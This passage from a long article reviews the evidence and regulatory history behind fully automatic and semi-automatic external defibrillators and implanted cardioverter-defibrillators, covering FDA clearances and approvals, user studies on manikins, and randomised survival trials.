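Evidence on how rescuers feel afterwards does not settle the question either, because neither of the following studies compared people who had pressed a button with people who had not. Zijlstra found no symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder among Dutch text-message volunteers who had helped at a cardiac arrest, even those who had felt a severe short-term impact. The European Resuscitation Council cites a large trial of public defibrillation in which few people needed help for psychological effects. These findings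 do suggest that fear of lasting distress is a weak reason either to remove the button or to keep it.

### Errors that have nothing to do with the button

With either type of defibrillator, someone must first attach the pads to bare skin. *AED Use by Untrained Bystanders* reports on 64 untrained volunteers who each used one of four randomly assigned AED models in a simulated arrest, with 16 people per model. Some never opened the pad packaging, some left the lining on, and others put the pads over clothing.

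The results depended heavily on the model. With two of the AEDs, every pad ended up on the manikin's skin, but with the other two, 50% and 44% of pads did not. Of the two models whose pads all reached the skin, one still had pads displaced in 56% of uses by enough that the shock could have been less effective, compared with 6% for the other.

In the Aachen study, 14.4% of the students misplaced the pads on their first attempt and 7.2% on their second. Pad errors were more common than the failures that a fully automatic device would prevent, whether those failures are measured by the Dutch or the Aachen figures. Easy-to-open packaging and clearer pictures on the pads would help users of both kinds of AED.

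## How regulators came to allow fully automatic external defibrillators

The FDA cleared fully automatic defibrillators for hospital patients in 1997 and for the public in 2004, before researchers began testing the shock button on manikins. It did so through a series of small decisions, and for each, the maker compared its machine with an older device.

### How AEDs avoided the stricter review

AEDs have been in Class III, whose devices normally need premarket approval, but for decades a rule for older types of device let makers sell them through 510(k) clearance. Under the American device law, which took effect on 28 May 1976, any new type of device goes into Class III automatically and needs approval. If a type was already on sale by then, even one in Class III, makers could sell it and any later machine that FDA judged equivalent through 510(k) clearance until FDA issued an order calling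 for approval applications. According to the Federal Register, FDA issued that order for AEDs in January 2015.

As a result, a maker only had to point to an earlier automatic machine, and the FDA did not have to treat delivering a shock without a human command as a new question.

### The Powerheart at the hospital bedside

The Powerheart, from the Californian company Cardiac Science, took this route. Staff attach it in advance to a hospital patient whose heart is at risk, so nobody has to fetch it in an emergency. A doctor programs the heart rate at which it should shock, whether it should also use the shape of the waves, and the energy of each shock. It then works without staff. The original model could give up to eight shocks, then no more until the rhythm had stayed non-shockable for 60 seconds or someone reset the machine.

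The FDA cleared the Powerheart AECD on 16 October 1997 as substantially equivalent to the Laerdal Heartstart 1000, an automatic defibrillator cleared in 1988, according to Innolitics' copy of the public summary, *POWERHEART AECD* (1997). The summary cites a clinical investigation but gives no patient numbers.

FDA had allowed the Powerheart on the market since 1997, but a later date also circulates. *Matters of the Heart* (Nighswonger, 2001), a trade magazine article published in March, reported that the device had received a "special" 510(k) clearance in January. Makers use that shorter route for changes to their own cleared devices. Innolitics' *POWERHEART AECD* (2000) records a special clearance on 24 January 2000 for a modified version, based on engineering and software tests without new patient data. It is unclear whether the article refers to January 2000 or January 2001.

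The main American evidence is a study of 155 patients at four centres over three years, and the figures Nighswonger published appear to come from the company. Martínez-Rubio, Kanaan and colleagues published a European trial, *Advances for Treating In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, in 2003, after the US clearances.

| | American study | European trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 155 | 117 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
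| Specificity | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| Average time to shock | 21 seconds | 14 seconds |

The FDA first allowed a trial of 10 patients at one hospital. After the company submitted data from the first six, the agency let it expand the trial to 235 patients at five centres, with the device in fully automatic mode, according to Clinica's *Cardiac Science gets FDA approval to expand Powerheart trials*. If the 155 patients belonged to this trial, it stopped well short of its planned size.

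The European trial is more informative because its errors were described in detail. According to *Abstract & Commentary*, a digest for clinicians, the device correctly identified all 499 shockable episodes and misclassified 35 of 1,489 non-shockable ones. Most of these errors occurred while a pacemaker was driving the heart, when the software counted T waves as extra beats. Nobody received an inappropriate shock, but this was partly because patients with pacemakers, whose rhythms the software was most likely to misclassify, could take part only with the device in advisory mode, in which it does not shock by itself.

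Both studies also slightly overstate the device's performance. More than half of the European patients were undergoing tests of the heart's electrical system or having a defibrillator implanted. During these procedures, doctors often provoke a dangerous rhythm on purpose, while the patient lies still and the signal is clean. There were commercial ties as well. *Initial clinical experience with a fully automatic in-hospital external cardioverter defibrillator* (Mattioni, 1999) was an early report on such a device, and Nighswonger quotes a Thomas Mattioni praising the Powerheart at a symposium that Cardiac Science sponsored.

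The possible benefit was still large. Another speaker at the symposium said the usual delay before a shock in hospital was five to seven minutes. If survival falls by 6% for each minute of delay, as in the Dutch study of arrests outside hospital, a shock after 21 seconds instead of six minutes would raise a patient's chance from, say, 30% to about 42%. But only about a quarter of arrests in hospital start with a shockable rhythm, according to *Automated external cardioversion defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest* (Ali, Bloom and colleagues, 2008). The paper, published more than ten years after the first clearance, sets out the design of a randomised trial of automatic defibrillation in monitored patients. FDA had cleared the Powerheart on evidence that it read rhythms accurately and shocked quickly, without a trial showing that more patients survived.

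### AEDs for the public and the home

Meanwhile, evidence was building that people with little training could use an AED safely. Nighswonger describes several early programmes:

- Casino security officers in the United States used AEDs on 105 people, and more than half left hospital alive. Survival was nearly 75% when the shock came within three minutes and about half when it came later.
- American Airlines crews used an AED on 200 people between 1997 and 1999. They shocked 15, of whom 6 survived, and the machines never recommended an inappropriate shock.
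- At Chicago's two main airports, 14 people had a cardiac arrest in the first ten months. Rescuers revived nine of them with an AED, and travellers, not trained staff, often operated the machine.

The airline figures are the most useful for judging automatic shocks. In 101 of the 200 cases the passenger had not lost consciousness, and the crew was using the AED as a heart monitor, outside its labelling. An executive at the AED maker Survivalink told Nighswonger that algorithms are designed for an unconscious patient without a pulse, and that making them safe against misuse might mean missing more shockable rhythms. Despite the crews' misuse, the device gave no false alarms, but with fewer than 200 non-shockable recordings, the study could not rule out an error rate of 1–2%.

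Congress also encouraged wider use. The Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of November 2000 gave people who buy or use AEDs federal protection from liability and required the health department to write guidelines for placing them in federal buildings.

The best test of public AEDs is the Public Access Defibrillation (PAD) trial, which Hallstrom and colleagues published in 2004. They randomly assigned 993 sites in North America, such as shopping centres and apartment blocks, to have volunteers trained in CPR alone or in CPR and AED use. There were 30 survivors among 128 treated arrests at the sites with AEDs and 15 among 107 at the sites without them (p = 0.03). The volunteers gave no inappropriate shocks. Only two of the survivors had collapsed in residential buildings, although most cardiac arrests happen at home.

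FDA allowed home use without waiting for a trial. In March 2001 it cleared the Powerheart monitor for use outside hospital, including at home, according to HospiMedica's *Defibrillator-Monitor Cleared by FDA for Home Use* (2001), although a doctor still had to attach it to a patient at risk. In August 2004, HospiMedica's *Fully Automatic AED for Public Settings* (2004) reported clearance of the first fully automatic AED in the Powerheart line, for public places or the home. A bystander attaches this device, which has no shock button. The following month, FDA allowed Philips to sell its HeartStart Home, a semi-automatic AED, without a prescription. The user of a device sold this way has only its label and voice prompts for guidance, so much of the argument was about whether people could follow them.

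The Home AED Trial (HAT), by Bardy and colleagues (2008), later tested whether having a defibrillator at home saves lives. It enrolled 7,001 people who had survived a heart attack but did not qualify for an implanted defibrillator. Half had a companion trained to call an ambulance and do CPR, and the other half also received an AED. Over about three years, 6.5% of the people without an AED died, compared with 6.4% of those with one.

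The trial failed to show a benefit mainly because the machines were rarely useful. Only 160 of the 450 deaths came from a sudden cardiac arrest of the kind a shock might correct, and many of those people collapsed away from home or with nobody watching. Companions used an AED on 32 people and shocked 14, of whom 4 survived. Nobody received an inappropriate shock. Removing the shock button would have made almost no difference, because most of the people who died never had an AED attached.

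The HAT machines had a shock button, as did most of those in the early public programmes, so none of these studies tested a fully automatic AED in public hands. They do support one indirectly, because the main danger of removing the button is that the machine will shock somebody who doesn't need it, and nobody in these studies received such a shock. The airline study is better evidence on this point than PAD and HAT, because its machines never recommended a mistaken shock, whereas in PAD and HAT a rescuer could in principle have withheld one.

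### The 2015 order

FDA was concerned about whether AEDs would work at all. On 25 January 2011, its outside advisers on heart devices recommended keeping AEDs in Class III and requiring premarket approval, partly because of faults revealed by recalls and adverse event reports. The agency published a proposed order in March 2013 and the final one in January 2015. Its press release cited 111 recalls, covering more than 2 million machines, and about 72,000 adverse event reports since 2005, according to Healio's *FDA reevaluates safety of automated external defibrillators* (2015).

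FDA received 66 comments on the proposal, and several commenters disputed the figures. One calculated that the rate of reports had not risen significantly between 2007 and 2011. Others objected that most reports came from failed self-tests. FDA answered that some of those failures pointed to design or manufacturing flaws, and that it had studied the reports to find such flaws.

ZOLL, one of the larger makers, received 915 reports on its AED Plus in two and a half years and had distributed about 462,000 of the machines by the end of 2015. That is roughly one report a year for every 1,200 machines, although some failures go unreported and some of the machines were no longer in service.

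The more persuasive part of FDA's argument was that 510(k) gave it too little power. The agency generally could not refuse clearance over a factory's breach of good manufacturing rules unless the breach was likely to cause a serious risk to health. Makers also did not have to report many of the design and parts changes that later led to recalls. Premarket approval closed both gaps. One commenter argued that off-the-shelf parts keep AEDs affordable and that stricter review would not have caught those parts' hidden faults. FDA accepted that approval might not eliminate recalls.

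Some commenters feared that the cost would make AEDs scarcer. FDA tried to prevent this by setting long deadlines, which it explained in a webinar for manufacturers (FDA, 2015). Makers had 90 days to announce that they would apply and 18 months to file, and they could keep selling in the meantime. Those that sold pads and batteries separately had five years.

FDA answered the comments in 19 groups, none of which concerns the shock button. The order defines an AED as a machine that either delivers the shock automatically or advises the user to deliver it, and it applies the same requirements to both kinds. One commenter proposed separate rules for professional and other models, with looser ones for professional models because trained staff can spot a malfunction. FDA refused because it did not think it had enough information to write adequate rules for either group.

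The order did require separate applications for professional and lay models, because their labelling and users differ. Otherwise, a maker could put several models of the same general type into one application. FDA expected these models to have the same clinical data, because a company's models usually share a rhythm algorithm and a shock waveform.

### What makers had to show for a machine without a button

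FDA applied this in the approvals that followed, for which ZOLL and Defibtech each submitted a single application covering models with and without a shock button. *AED Plus and Fully Automatic AED Plus* (2017) and *Lifeline/ReviveR DDU-100* (2018), Innolitics' copies of FDA's approval summaries, give the details.

| | ZOLL | Defibtech |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the application | One with a button, one without | Four with a button, two without |
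| First model without a button to get 510(k) clearance | October 2012 | January 2013 (the DDU-120) |
| Premarket approval | May 2017 | February 2018 |
| Source of the evidence on shocks in patients | Earlier studies of ZOLL's own waveform | Published studies of Philips' waveform |
| User test of the model without a button | 21 health professionals trained to use an AED | 15 people, in a programme for untrained users |
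| Contact with the manikin during the shock | None | None |

Neither company ran a clinical trial of its automatic model. ZOLL's application contained no new studies, and FDA relied on those it had seen in earlier 510(k) submissions. Defibtech used clinical evidence from a competitor, Philips, after comparing recordings of the two companies' electrical pulses and finding them almost identical. It cited a European trial in which the first Philips shock ended fibrillation in 52 of 54 patients, compared with 36 of 61 for an older type of pulse. Such data show that the shock works, and they are equally valid whether a person or the machine triggers it.

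The only evidence about removing the button came from two small tests on manikins. ZOLL's automatic model has nearly the same software as its semi-automatic one. When switched on, it announces that it is fully automatic. Before delivering a shock, it tells people not to touch the patient, counts down from three and sounds a tone. The old shock button becomes a warning light. ZOLL also tested two mix-ups, in which a user mistakes a semi-automatic machine for an automatic one, or the factory ships a machine labelled "automatic" with semi-automatic software. In either case, the user might wait for a shock that never comes. All 21 participants pressed the button when they had to.

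The test had only 21 participants, too few to rule out much. If one user in eight touched the patient during an automatic shock, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the 21 did. The participants were also professionals, which matches ZOLL's labelling restricting the device to trained users, but anyone may pick up an AED from a wall.

Defibtech's lay users are a better match for such a rescuer, but their results are less reassuring. Across its four user studies, the share of people who delivered a shock ranged from 86.7% to 96.8%. The groups had 15, 17, 19 and 31 people, and only 13 out of 15 gives 86.7%, so the lowest score must come from the group of 15, which used the automatic model, the DDU-120. Two people in a group that size could fail by chance, and the failures may have involved the pads. Still, the result is no evidence that removing the button made the machine easier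 to use.

Both tests counted contact between the user and the manikin. In the trial by Hosmans and colleagues, where a bystander held the victim's arm, someone was touching the victim during about two-thirds of the automatic shocks. Those results came out in 2008, before regulators cleared either company's device, and a larger test with bystanders would have cost little.

Reports of real failures give a reason to remove the shock button that FDA does not spell out in its summary. ZOLL had 25 reports of deaths and could examine the machine in seven of them. In four of the seven, the machine failed to prepare an advised shock because the user had pressed the button too early. On the automatic model the button is only a light, so this mistake should be impossible. The reports do not separate ZOLL's two models, which the company used to sell under one name, so their records cannot be compared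 directly. Of Defibtech's 17 reports of deaths, 12 involved mistakes such as a neglected battery or badly attached pads, which would make either kind of defibrillator fail.

Regulators therefore required no separate trial to remove the shock button, which was reasonable on the whole. When insulin pumps went from only stopping insulin to also giving more of it, their software had to make a new kind of decision, which could go wrong in new ways. An AED's software makes the same decision with or without the button, and engineers can measure its errors on recorded heart rhythms. In ZOLL's tests, it wrongly advised a shock for about one of 3,144 adult recordings in the non-shockable groups, so a rescuer would have few mistakes to catch. However, the recordings are cleaner than the signal in a moving vehicle.

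The weakness in FDA's approach is that the tests could not show how often a person would have stopped a wrong shock, or how often people fail to stand clear in a crowd. The Dutch recordings suggest that rescuers withhold some wrong shocks but also some needed ones. FDA could have asked makers to collect such data after approval. It asked ZOLL for yearly reports on returned machines, malfunctions and the success of shocks, but the published conditions do not require a comparison of the two models.

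FDA also approved automatic and semi-automatic versions of the newer Powerheart AEDs in one application, and it approved an AED from Avive, a later entrant to the market, that it describes simply as fully automatic.

### Europe, Australia and Japan

European law reached a similar position by classifying AEDs according to what the software decides. AEDs were in Class IIb, the second-highest class, until the Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021 and moved them to Class III, the highest. Rule 22 of the regulation covers devices that treat patients and have a diagnostic function that largely determines the treatment, and it names AEDs and closed-loop systems as examples. A semi-automatic AED makes the same diagnosis as a fully automatic one, so both are in Class III. Australia adopted a similar rule in 2021.

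Europe and the United States therefore both put AEDs in Class III, but they classify automatic insulin dosing systems differently. FDA moved the dosing software down to Class II, while Europe's Rule 22 puts such systems in Class III.

Makers of Class III devices in Europe normally have to run clinical investigations, but the regulation makes exceptions for modified versions of a company's own device and for older products with enough clinical data. A company that removes the shock button from an established AED can probably use one of these exceptions, much as ZOLL relied on its earlier studies. AEDs certified under the old law can stay on sale until the end of 2027 if their makers have applied for the new certificate.

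Japan took longer, approving its first "auto-shock" AED only in 2021, although it had allowed ordinary citizens to use AEDs since 2004. Supporters argue that people hesitate to press the button and feel responsible for the result. Others worry that people taught to expect a button may not move away in time, so the machines carry a special logo. The case of the three Aachen students who turned off an automatic device while looking for a button suggests that this worry is realistic.

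### What resuscitation guidelines advise

Resuscitation guidelines have given little weight to whether an AED is fully or semi-automatic. The European Resuscitation Council's 2015 guidelines cited manikin studies in which fully automatic AEDs were at least as safe as semi-automatic ones, but noted that there were no patient data to confirm this. The American and European guidelines of October 2025 concentrate on getting an AED to the patient quickly, and tell lay rescuers to switch it on and follow its prompts, instructions that work for either kind.

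The buyer chooses between an automatic and a semi-automatic model. An automatic model makes most sense in places such as a sports club or a village hall, where the rescuer may be alone and untrained. An organisation that owns both kinds should train its people on both, because someone used to the automatic model may wait for a shock that the semi-automatic one will not give until they press the button.

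## Implanted defibrillators: the evidence behind automatic shocks

Even a fully automatic AED needs someone to fetch it and attach its pads. Michel Mirowski, a cardiologist, wanted to protect people who might collapse alone. His friend and former chief, Harry Heller, had died suddenly in 1966 after repeated episodes of ventricular tachycardia. In 1969 Mirowski and Morton Mower, a colleague at Sinai Hospital in Baltimore, began work on a defibrillator that doctors could implant.

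Implanted defibrillators deliver shocks automatically because the patient cannot press a button. A person whose heart stops pumping typically loses consciousness within about ten seconds, and the early devices took 10–30 seconds to recognise the rhythm, charge and fire. An ambulance takes minutes, and patients were usually dead by the time paramedics arrived, according to Invention & Technology's *A Shock To The System*. Mirowski, Reid and Mower (1980), reporting on the first three people to receive the device, described its purpose as protection "whenever and wherever" the arrhythmia struck.

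This argument is weaker for ventricular tachycardia, because some patients stay awake and could in principle accept or refuse a shock. The early devices did not give them that choice. A doctor decided beforehand who should have the device and at what heart rate it should act, and staff could later switch it off by holding a magnet over it.

### How the first devices recognised a dangerous rhythm

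Mirowski and Mower's first laboratory model measured blood pressure in the heart's right lower chamber. If the pressure disappeared, the device charged and gave a shock of 30–50 joules about 50 seconds after fibrillation began. Pressure shows directly whether the heart is pumping, but the sensor proved unreliable, so the team switched to sensing the heart's electrical signal.

Alois Langer, an engineer at the small company Medrad, devised the new detection rule, called the probability density function. It is based on how much time the signal spends at its baseline, the flat level between beats. At rest, a normal heart trace is flat for most of each second, while fibrillation produces waves that cross the baseline and spend little time there. A sine wave with a peak height of 10 units, for example, spends only about 6% of its time within 1 unit of the baseline.

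The rule has a weakness at high heart rates, since the flat stretches also shrink when a healthy heart beats fast. Some ventricular tachycardias have the opposite problem, with enough flat signal between beats to look normal. The second version of the device, the AID-B, therefore also counted the heart rate through a separate lead. King-Rankine, Maloney and colleagues (1985), in *The initial case at The Cleveland Clinic Foundation of the automatic implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*, describe how it worked:

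1. The device monitored the heart rate and the shape of the signal continuously. Both had to meet its criteria before it would act.
2. It charged and delivered a first shock of about 25 joules, timed to avoid the vulnerable part of the heartbeat.
3. If the arrhythmia continued, it gave up to three more shocks of 30 joules each.
4. After the fourth shock, it could not treat another episode until it had recorded 35 seconds without fibrillation.

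The limit of four shocks saved the battery and capped how many shocks a misreading could cause, but a patient still in fibrillation after the fourth depended on outside help. The original model was "committed", meaning that once it began charging for a shock, it delivered the shock even if the heart recovered in the meantime. The AEDs described earlier keep checking the rhythm and can cancel the shock.

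The AID-B weighed 298 grams, and surgeons placed it under the skin of the abdomen. They usually had to open the chest to attach an electrode to the heart. The battery lasted about three years or 100 shocks.

### Why colleagues resisted the idea

Mirowski and Mower published their proposal in 1970. Bernard Lown, who had helped make the modern external defibrillator standard, attacked it with a co-author in an editorial in the journal *Circulation* (Lown and Axelrod (1972), in *Implanted standby defibrillators*). Klein and Nisam (2015), in *Michel Mirowski and the beginning of a new era of fighting sudden arrhythmic death*, recount his objections:

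- The shock might damage the heart muscle, and the pulse used in external machines might not suit electrodes inside the heart.
- The device might fail to recognise fibrillation, or fail to work after months on standby.
- Testing it would require doctors to cause fibrillation on purpose, which Lown thought ethically doubtful.
- Doctors had no precise way to identify who would need it, so many people would carry the burden of a device to save very few.

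Lown called the implanted defibrillator "an imperfect solution in search of a plausible and practical application". He thought the rare patient with frequent fibrillation would do better with drugs in a coronary care unit, a hospital ward with constant heart monitoring.

The argument continued in print for another year. Arthur Moss, a cardiologist in Rochester, New York, sided with Mirowski, replying that nobody was clairvoyant enough to know that someone else's research would prove impractical. That was a fair reason to do the research, but Moss did not answer Lown's question about which patients needed the device.

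Medtronic, already a well-known pacemaker maker, turned down Mirowski's defibrillator project, citing technical obstacles and poor sales prospects. According to the Heart Rhythm Society's *First Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator (ICD)*, critics accused him of trying to build "a bomb inside the body". Van Welsenes, Borleffs and colleagues (2011) note in *Improvements in 25 Years of Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Therapy* that many physicians considered the treatment unethical even after the first implants.

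The team first answered the technical objections with experiments. In 1971 and 1972, they tested 11 patients during bypass surgery with shocks from a catheter inside the heart, and one to three shocks of 5–15 joules ended the fibrillation in nine. In 1975, a fully implanted device ended 17 of 18 episodes in five dogs. Mirowski showed a film of a dog collapsing and getting up again, and some colleagues accused him of training it. He convinced them only by adding the heart trace to the film.

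### Causing fibrillation to test the device

Levi Watkins, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, implanted the first device in a patient on 4 February 1980. The patient was a 57-year-old woman who had suffered many episodes of fibrillation after a heart attack. According to the online magazine American Kahani, the team then put her heart into fibrillation and waited about 15 seconds while she lost consciousness. They were preparing to use an external defibrillator when the implanted one fired. The wait was close to the time the device normally needed, though it may have looked like a failure.

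Doctors tested the device by inducing fibrillation, usually with alternating current, to see whether it recognised the rhythm and whether its shock was strong enough. The Cleveland patient was a 60-year-old man whose doctors had shocked his heart more than 20 times in one day a few weeks earlier. His device took 13 seconds to recognise the rhythm and charge, and one 27-joule shock ended the fibrillation.

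The doctors tested him again four days after the operation, this time while he was awake. He described the shock as something suddenly striking him in the chest, painful but tolerable. Over the next six months the device ended nine spontaneous episodes.

Lown's ethical objection to this testing was reasonable, because it exposes the patient to a lethal rhythm. But the patients in the first trials had already survived at least two cardiac arrests, and a controlled test with an external defibrillator ready was much safer than finding out at home that the device did not work.

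### What the early patients showed

In 1983, Mirowski's team published the main early results, from 52 people who had survived several cardiac arrests and were followed for an average of 14.4 months. In hospital, the devices ended 82 spontaneous arrhythmias and 81 of the 99 that doctors induced. Outside hospital, they ended 62 episodes in 17 patients. Twelve patients died. The researchers put the first-year death rate at 22.9% and calculated that it would have been 48% without the device.

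The induced arrhythmias are strong evidence only that the shocks could stop an arrhythmia. Ventricular fibrillation rarely stops by itself in an adult, so when it stops right after a shock, a control group isn't needed to conclude that the shock worked. The devices failed to end 18 episodes, so the early models did not guarantee protection.

In a second series, doctors at Stanford followed 70 patients for an average of about nine months. These patients had survived an average of 1.9 cardiac arrests and had tried four drugs without improvement. At 12 months, an estimated 98.2% had avoided sudden death, and 89.9% had not died of any heart or blood-vessel cause.

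In the Stanford series, the devices gave 463 shocks to 37 patients, and the doctors could not establish the precise reason for most of them. Almost all the devices relied on heart rate alone, so exercise or a fast rhythm from the upper chambers could have set them off. The external monitor could report the number of shocks, but there was no heart trace to show why they happened. The doctors listed this uncertainty and the unpleasantness of the shocks as the main clinical problems.

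### The 1985 approval

FDA received the application for premarket approval on 26 September 1983 and approved the device on 4 October 1985, according to beudamed's *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator (Non-Crt)*, a copy of the agency's record. The approval covered two groups at high risk of sudden death:

- People who had survived at least one cardiac arrest, presumably caused by a dangerous ventricular rhythm and not by a heart attack under way at the time.
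- People who had never had an arrest but had recurrent ventricular arrhythmias, and in whom doctors could still induce a sustained rhythm with dangerously low blood pressure despite the usual drugs.

Both groups also needed a full cardiac examination, including a test in which doctors try to provoke the arrhythmia with electrodes in the heart.

The limits on who could receive the device did much to justify FDA's approval. Most of these patients had run out of other treatments, and their risk of another cardiac arrest was high enough to outweigh the risks of chest surgery and unexplained shocks. FDA had good evidence that the device could end a fatal rhythm, but nobody had measured how much longer patients lived with it than without it.

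### Counting each first shock as a death

Without a control group, researchers had to estimate how many patients would have died without the device. They often treated the first shock as the moment of death. *Survival of Patients with the Automatic Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator* (Mercando, Furman and colleagues, 1988) applied this method to 37 patients, 21 of whom had received spontaneous shocks.

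| Time after implantation | Actual survival | Survival if the first shock had been a death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 81% | 56% |
| 2 years | 77% | 42% |
| 3 years | 68% | 29% |
| 4 years | 53% | 14% |

The table appears to show that the device more than halved deaths in the first three years. An earlier analysis by Watkins and colleagues, which King-Rankine and colleagues reproduce, compared patients' actual survival with a "hypothetical" survival that was not observed in any group of patients. For patients who had the device implanted without other heart surgery, it reported an increase in one-year survival from a hypothetical 45% to an actual 75%.

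The method exaggerates the benefit because a tachycardia may stop by itself or leave the patient conscious. A shock may also be a response to a harmless rhythm, as some of the unexplained shocks at Stanford probably were. Ambulance crews would have shocked some of the patients who collapsed. The patients are also a selected group, because a person has to survive one arrest, and often several, to reach a specialist centre. Mercando and colleagues' 37 patients came from about 600 whom the hospital had evaluated.

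Even with their favourable method, Mercando and colleagues concluded that long-term survival was poor. Only an estimated 20% of patients died suddenly within four years, but 47% died of any cause. Many had badly damaged hearts and, though spared a fatal arrhythmia, later died of heart failure.

Stuart Connolly and Salim Yusuf argued in 1992 that only randomised trials could settle whether implanted defibrillators benefited patients. Others held that doctors already knew the device prevented sudden death, so assigning survivors of cardiac arrest to drugs would deny them effective treatment. In *An AVID Dissent* (1994), the cardiologist Richard Fogoros made this case against the largest trial of such patients.

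By then, a drug trial had seriously weakened the case for Lown's preferred alternative. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, Echt and colleagues (1991) gave heart-attack survivors drugs known to suppress extra heartbeats. Sixty-three of 755 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats as expected but still killed people, which showed that stopping an arrhythmia was not enough to prove that patients lived longer.

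### The randomised trials

Four large trials then compared patients who received a defibrillator with patients who did not. Several of the trials enrolled people who had never had a cardiac arrest. The main criterion for enrollment was usually the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the left lower chamber that the heart pumps out with each beat. A normal ejection fraction is above about 50%.

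| Trial | Patients | Deaths with the device | Deaths without it | Typical follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADIT (1996) | 196 with a past heart attack, ejection fraction of 35% or less, and an inducible arrhythmia that a drug did not suppress | 15.8% | 38.6% | 27 months |
| AVID (1997) | 1,016 who had survived fibrillation or a dangerous tachycardia | 15.8% | 24.0% | 18 months |
| MADIT II (2002) | 1,232 with a past heart attack and ejection fraction of 30% or less | 14.2% | 19.8% | 20 months |
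| SCD-HeFT (2005) | 2,521 with heart failure and ejection fraction of 35% or less | 22% | 29% | 45 months |

These figures imply that doctors had to implant about 4 devices to prevent one death in MADIT, 12 in AVID, 18 in MADIT II and 14 in SCD-HeFT, over follow-up periods of different lengths. The benefit per patient was smaller in the broader groups, as expected when a smaller share of patients are about to have a cardiac arrest.

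MADIT, by Moss and colleagues, had the most striking result but is the least reliable of the four. It was small, and more patients in the defibrillator group took beta-blockers, drugs that themselves reduce deaths after a heart attack. The device probably helped, but by less than the reported figures.

The AVID trial directly tested defibrillators in the group of patients for whom FDA had approved them 12 years earlier. The comparison group mostly took amiodarone, the best available drug for these rhythms. Three years after entering the trial, 75.4% of patients with a defibrillator were alive, compared with 64.1% of those on drugs. Deaths were about 31% lower with a defibrillator, well short of the 55% reduction that the first-shock method gave for Mercando and colleagues' patients at three years. Amiodarone may explain some of the gap between the two reductions, because it could have prevented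 some deaths in the comparison group. Defibrillators extended life by an average of only 2.7 months over those three years, although a gain that accumulates over time looks small when a trial stops early.

SCD-HeFT, by Bardy and colleagues, is a better check on the method. It compared a defibrillator with placebo as well as with amiodarone, which did not reduce deaths. In the defibrillator group, 21% of patients received at least one shock for fibrillation or rapid ventricular tachycardia. If all of these patients would otherwise have died, mortality without the device could have been as high as 43%, but it was 29% in the placebo group. Even an appropriate shock therefore often does not prevent a death.

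Together, the trials confirmed the early researchers' claim that the device prolonged life in people at high risk of fatal arrhythmias, but showed that the researchers had overstated the size of the benefit.

### How the approved group widened

After MADIT, doctors could implant the device in some people who had never had a sustained arrhythmia, as long as a test could provoke one. In July 2002, based on MADIT II, FDA extended the approval of Guidant's devices to people with a past heart attack and an ejection fraction of 30% or less, without requiring the test. The agency made this decision eight months after the trial stopped and did not consult an advisory panel.

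FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2002) breaks down the deaths in MADIT II by cause. Arrhythmia killed 3.8% of patients with a defibrillator and 9.8% of those without. Other heart problems killed more of the patients with the device, 6.1% compared with 4.5%. Complications of heart failure were also more common with the device, affecting 22.9% of patients compared with 16.6%. This is partly because people who avoid a sudden death live long enough for their heart failure to get worse. Some devices of that period also paced the heart more often than necessary, which can weaken it.

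In January 2005, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, extended its coverage of implanted defibrillators to many patients like those in SCD-HeFT. Most of the newly eligible people had never had a cardiac arrest, and most would never need a shock. When the device was first implanted 25 years earlier, it was a last resort for people who had survived several arrests.

Two trials showed that a high risk of arrhythmia does not by itself mean that a defibrillator will reduce overall deaths. In the CABG Patch trial, Bigger and colleagues (1997) implanted defibrillators during bypass surgery in patients with weak hearts. Of the 446 patients with the device, 101 died, compared with 95 of the 454 without it. Bypass surgery may already have reduced the risk of arrhythmia. In DINAMIT, Hohnloser and colleagues (2004) implanted the device 6 to 40 days after a heart attack. Deaths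 from arrhythmia fell from 29 to 12, but other deaths rose from 29 to 50, so the totals were nearly the same. *Who Benefits From a Defibrillator*, a review of the randomised trials, identifies competing risks of death as one of their main themes.

### Whether doctors still need to induce fibrillation

For about three decades, doctors routinely induced fibrillation at the end of the implant operation to test the device, as Mirowski's team had done. By the 2000s, the case for this test had weakened. Surgeons could now run the leads through a vein instead of opening the chest. A two-way pulse had cut the energy needed to stop fibrillation by more than 30%, so devices had more energy in reserve. The test could also cause a stroke or, rarely, fibrillation that doctors could not stop.

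A single test is also a poor way to find the few unreliable devices. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 patients have a device that works 95% of the time, and the other 50 have one that works half the time. If each device were tested once, about 48 in the first group and 25 in the second would fail. About two-thirds of the failures would be in reliable devices, and half of the unreliable devices would pass.

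In the SIMPLE trial, Healey and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 2,500 patients to receive a defibrillator with or without defibrillation testing during implantation, and followed them for an average of about three years. A failed shock or death from arrhythmia occurred in 90 of 1,247 patients without testing and 104 of 1,253 with it. The upper end of the confidence interval was a 14% higher risk without testing. Complications were slightly less common without testing, but the difference could be due to chance.

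This is good evidence for leaving out the test in routine operations with leads placed through a vein. It does not necessarily apply to newer devices that lie entirely under the skin, because their shock has to cross the chest wall and needs much more energy. It also does not show that the early doctors were wrong to test, because their devices failed to end about one in five induced arrhythmias and they had no other way to find out which patients were unprotected.

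### Who still benefits

Heart failure treatment has improved since the main defibrillator trials, so the devices now have fewer arrests to stop. Shen and colleagues (2017) examined 12 drug trials with about 40,000 heart-failure patients, none of whom had a defibrillator when they enrolled. The rate of sudden death fell by 44% between the mid-1990s and 2014. In the SCD-HeFT trial, the device lowered five-year mortality by about 7 percentage points. If the benefit shrank in the same proportion as sudden deaths, it would now be about 4 points, and doctors would need to implant 25 devices instead of 14 to prevent one death over five years.

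The DANISH trial (Køber and colleagues, 2016) supports this concern for people whose heart failure did not come from blocked arteries. It randomly assigned 1,116 patients to receive a defibrillator or not. All were already receiving good drug treatment, and more than half also had a pacemaker that coordinates the heart's two sides. Over about five and a half years, 21.6% of those with a defibrillator died, compared with 23.4% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The device roughly halved sudden deaths, from 8.2% of patients to 4.3%, but most deaths were not sudden.

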